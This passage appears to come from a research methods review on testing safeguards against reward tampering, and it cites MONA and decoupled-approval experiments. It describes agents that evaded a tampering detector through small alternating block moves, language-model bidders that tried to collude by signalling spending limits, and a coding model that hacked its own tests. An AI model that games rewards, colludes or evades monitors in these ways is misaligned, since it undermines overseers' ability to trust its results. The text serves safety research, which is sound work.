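| Training to convergence | The return or tampering rate is still changing when training stops |
| Several seeds | The methods differ no more than repeated runs of one method do, or tampering returns in some runs |
| True reward on held-out cases | The score used in training rises while performance on the held-out cases falls |
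| Tests of the approver on untaken actions | The approver ranks tampering or useless actions above good ones in the same state |

The learned-approval agent passes the first check only if it did clearly better than an untrained agent. DA-PG passes in Unlock Door, where it earned nearly as much as the secure-reward agent and collected more apples than it could have without learning.

#### A baseline that learns the hack

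Comparing agents with and without a safeguard is informative only if the agent without it learns to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues had to leave one experiment out of their main results because the agents didn't learn to tamper even without the safeguard. In that experiment, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to have the higher spending limit in half of them. They could have earned more by letting the agent with the higher limit win each auction for a penny.

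The researchers expected ordinary training to find this arrangement and MONA to avoid it. Some of the ordinary agents tried to coordinate by telling each other their limits, and others hinted at their limits by always opening at a half or a quarter of them. But both groups eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspected that their training set-up was at fault. If they had run only the MONA agents, they might have credited MONA with preventing a hack that the ordinary agents did not learn either.

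A similar problem arose in early versions of the experiment in which a model wrote tests and then code. The model tried to cheat so rarely that both kinds of training produced safe behaviour. In the final version, the researchers confirmed that both agents had tried the hack during training, so a lack of exploration could not explain why only one of them learned it.

For decoupled approval, the relevant baseline is a coupled agent with the same approver, learning rule and discount factor. If any of these differs, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the independent queries. The approver has to match because its judgments can also reduce tampering. In Seek-Avoid, where the evaluator penalised tampering, even the coupled agents rarely tampered.

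#### Long enough training and enough runs

Tampering can appear late in training. In Unlock Door, agents trained against a detector eventually evaded it by spinning between the two blocks of a register and moving each one slightly at a time, whereas the standard agent just moved one block to its target position. If Uesato and colleagues had stopped training before the agents found this technique, the detector would have seemed to work. They avoided that mistake by evaluating agents only after their performance had levelled off.

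An agent may go a long time without discovering a rare opportunity to tamper, so a flat curve doesn't prove that tampering will never appear. Researchers can shorten the wait by starting from a policy that already tampers, as in the test with the always-hacking agent.

More evaluation episodes measure one trained agent more precisely, but they cannot make up for too few training runs, because the next run may produce an agent that behaves differently. In the cooperation game described earlier, a myopic agent learned the unwanted behaviour in 10 of 30 runs. At that rate, a researcher who trained one agent would miss it two times out of three. The chance of missing it would fall to 44 per cent with two runs and to less than 2 per cent with ten.

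This makes two seeds a weak test for occasional failures. Most of the Unlock Door results come from two seeds, and although the two runs agreed closely, they could still have missed such failures. Farquhar and colleagues used ten runs per method in the test-writing experiment and in their PPO comparison in Camera Dropbox.

#### A true measure and room to improve

Whether an agent has learned the right thing cannot be judged from its training score alone. In the test-writing experiment, every problem came with 10 to 20 tests that the agent never saw. The ordinary agents, which were hacking, got higher training scores than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on these hidden tests.

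The researchers also had to make sure learning would be visible. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at simple programming problems, so a MONA agent might have scored well without learning anything from training. They therefore told the model it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. This lowered its initial performance and left room for improvement, though they believe it also affected how the model explored.

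A real task may have no hidden tests. The nearest equivalent is a set of judgements on new cases, made with more time and care than the training labels and kept where the agent cannot influence them.

#### Comparing actions in the same state

An approval model can predict outcomes well and still be useless for choosing actions. Suppose a logistic classifier has one set of weights for positions and another for moves, but none for combinations of the two. Each position adds the same amount to every move's score, so the classifier ranks the moves in the same order in every position. It may predict accurately which recorded episodes will succeed, because a box next to the hole makes success more likely whatever the agent does next. But it cannot represent that pushing left is correct in one position and wrong in another.

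The approval model's accuracy on recorded episodes would hide this weakness. A better test compares the model's scores for several actions, including ones the agent did not take, in each of several states it was not trained on. In a simulator, a researcher can try each action and calculate its true value. With human labels, the same people can judge several actions in each state.

Unlock Door included a partial test of this kind. The approver was the secure-reward agent's own Q-network, so that agent's high return shows that the network usually ranked a good action first, but it shows less about how the network ranked the other actions. A designer who trains an approval model from human labels would have to test those rankings separately, especially for actions that could change the feedback.
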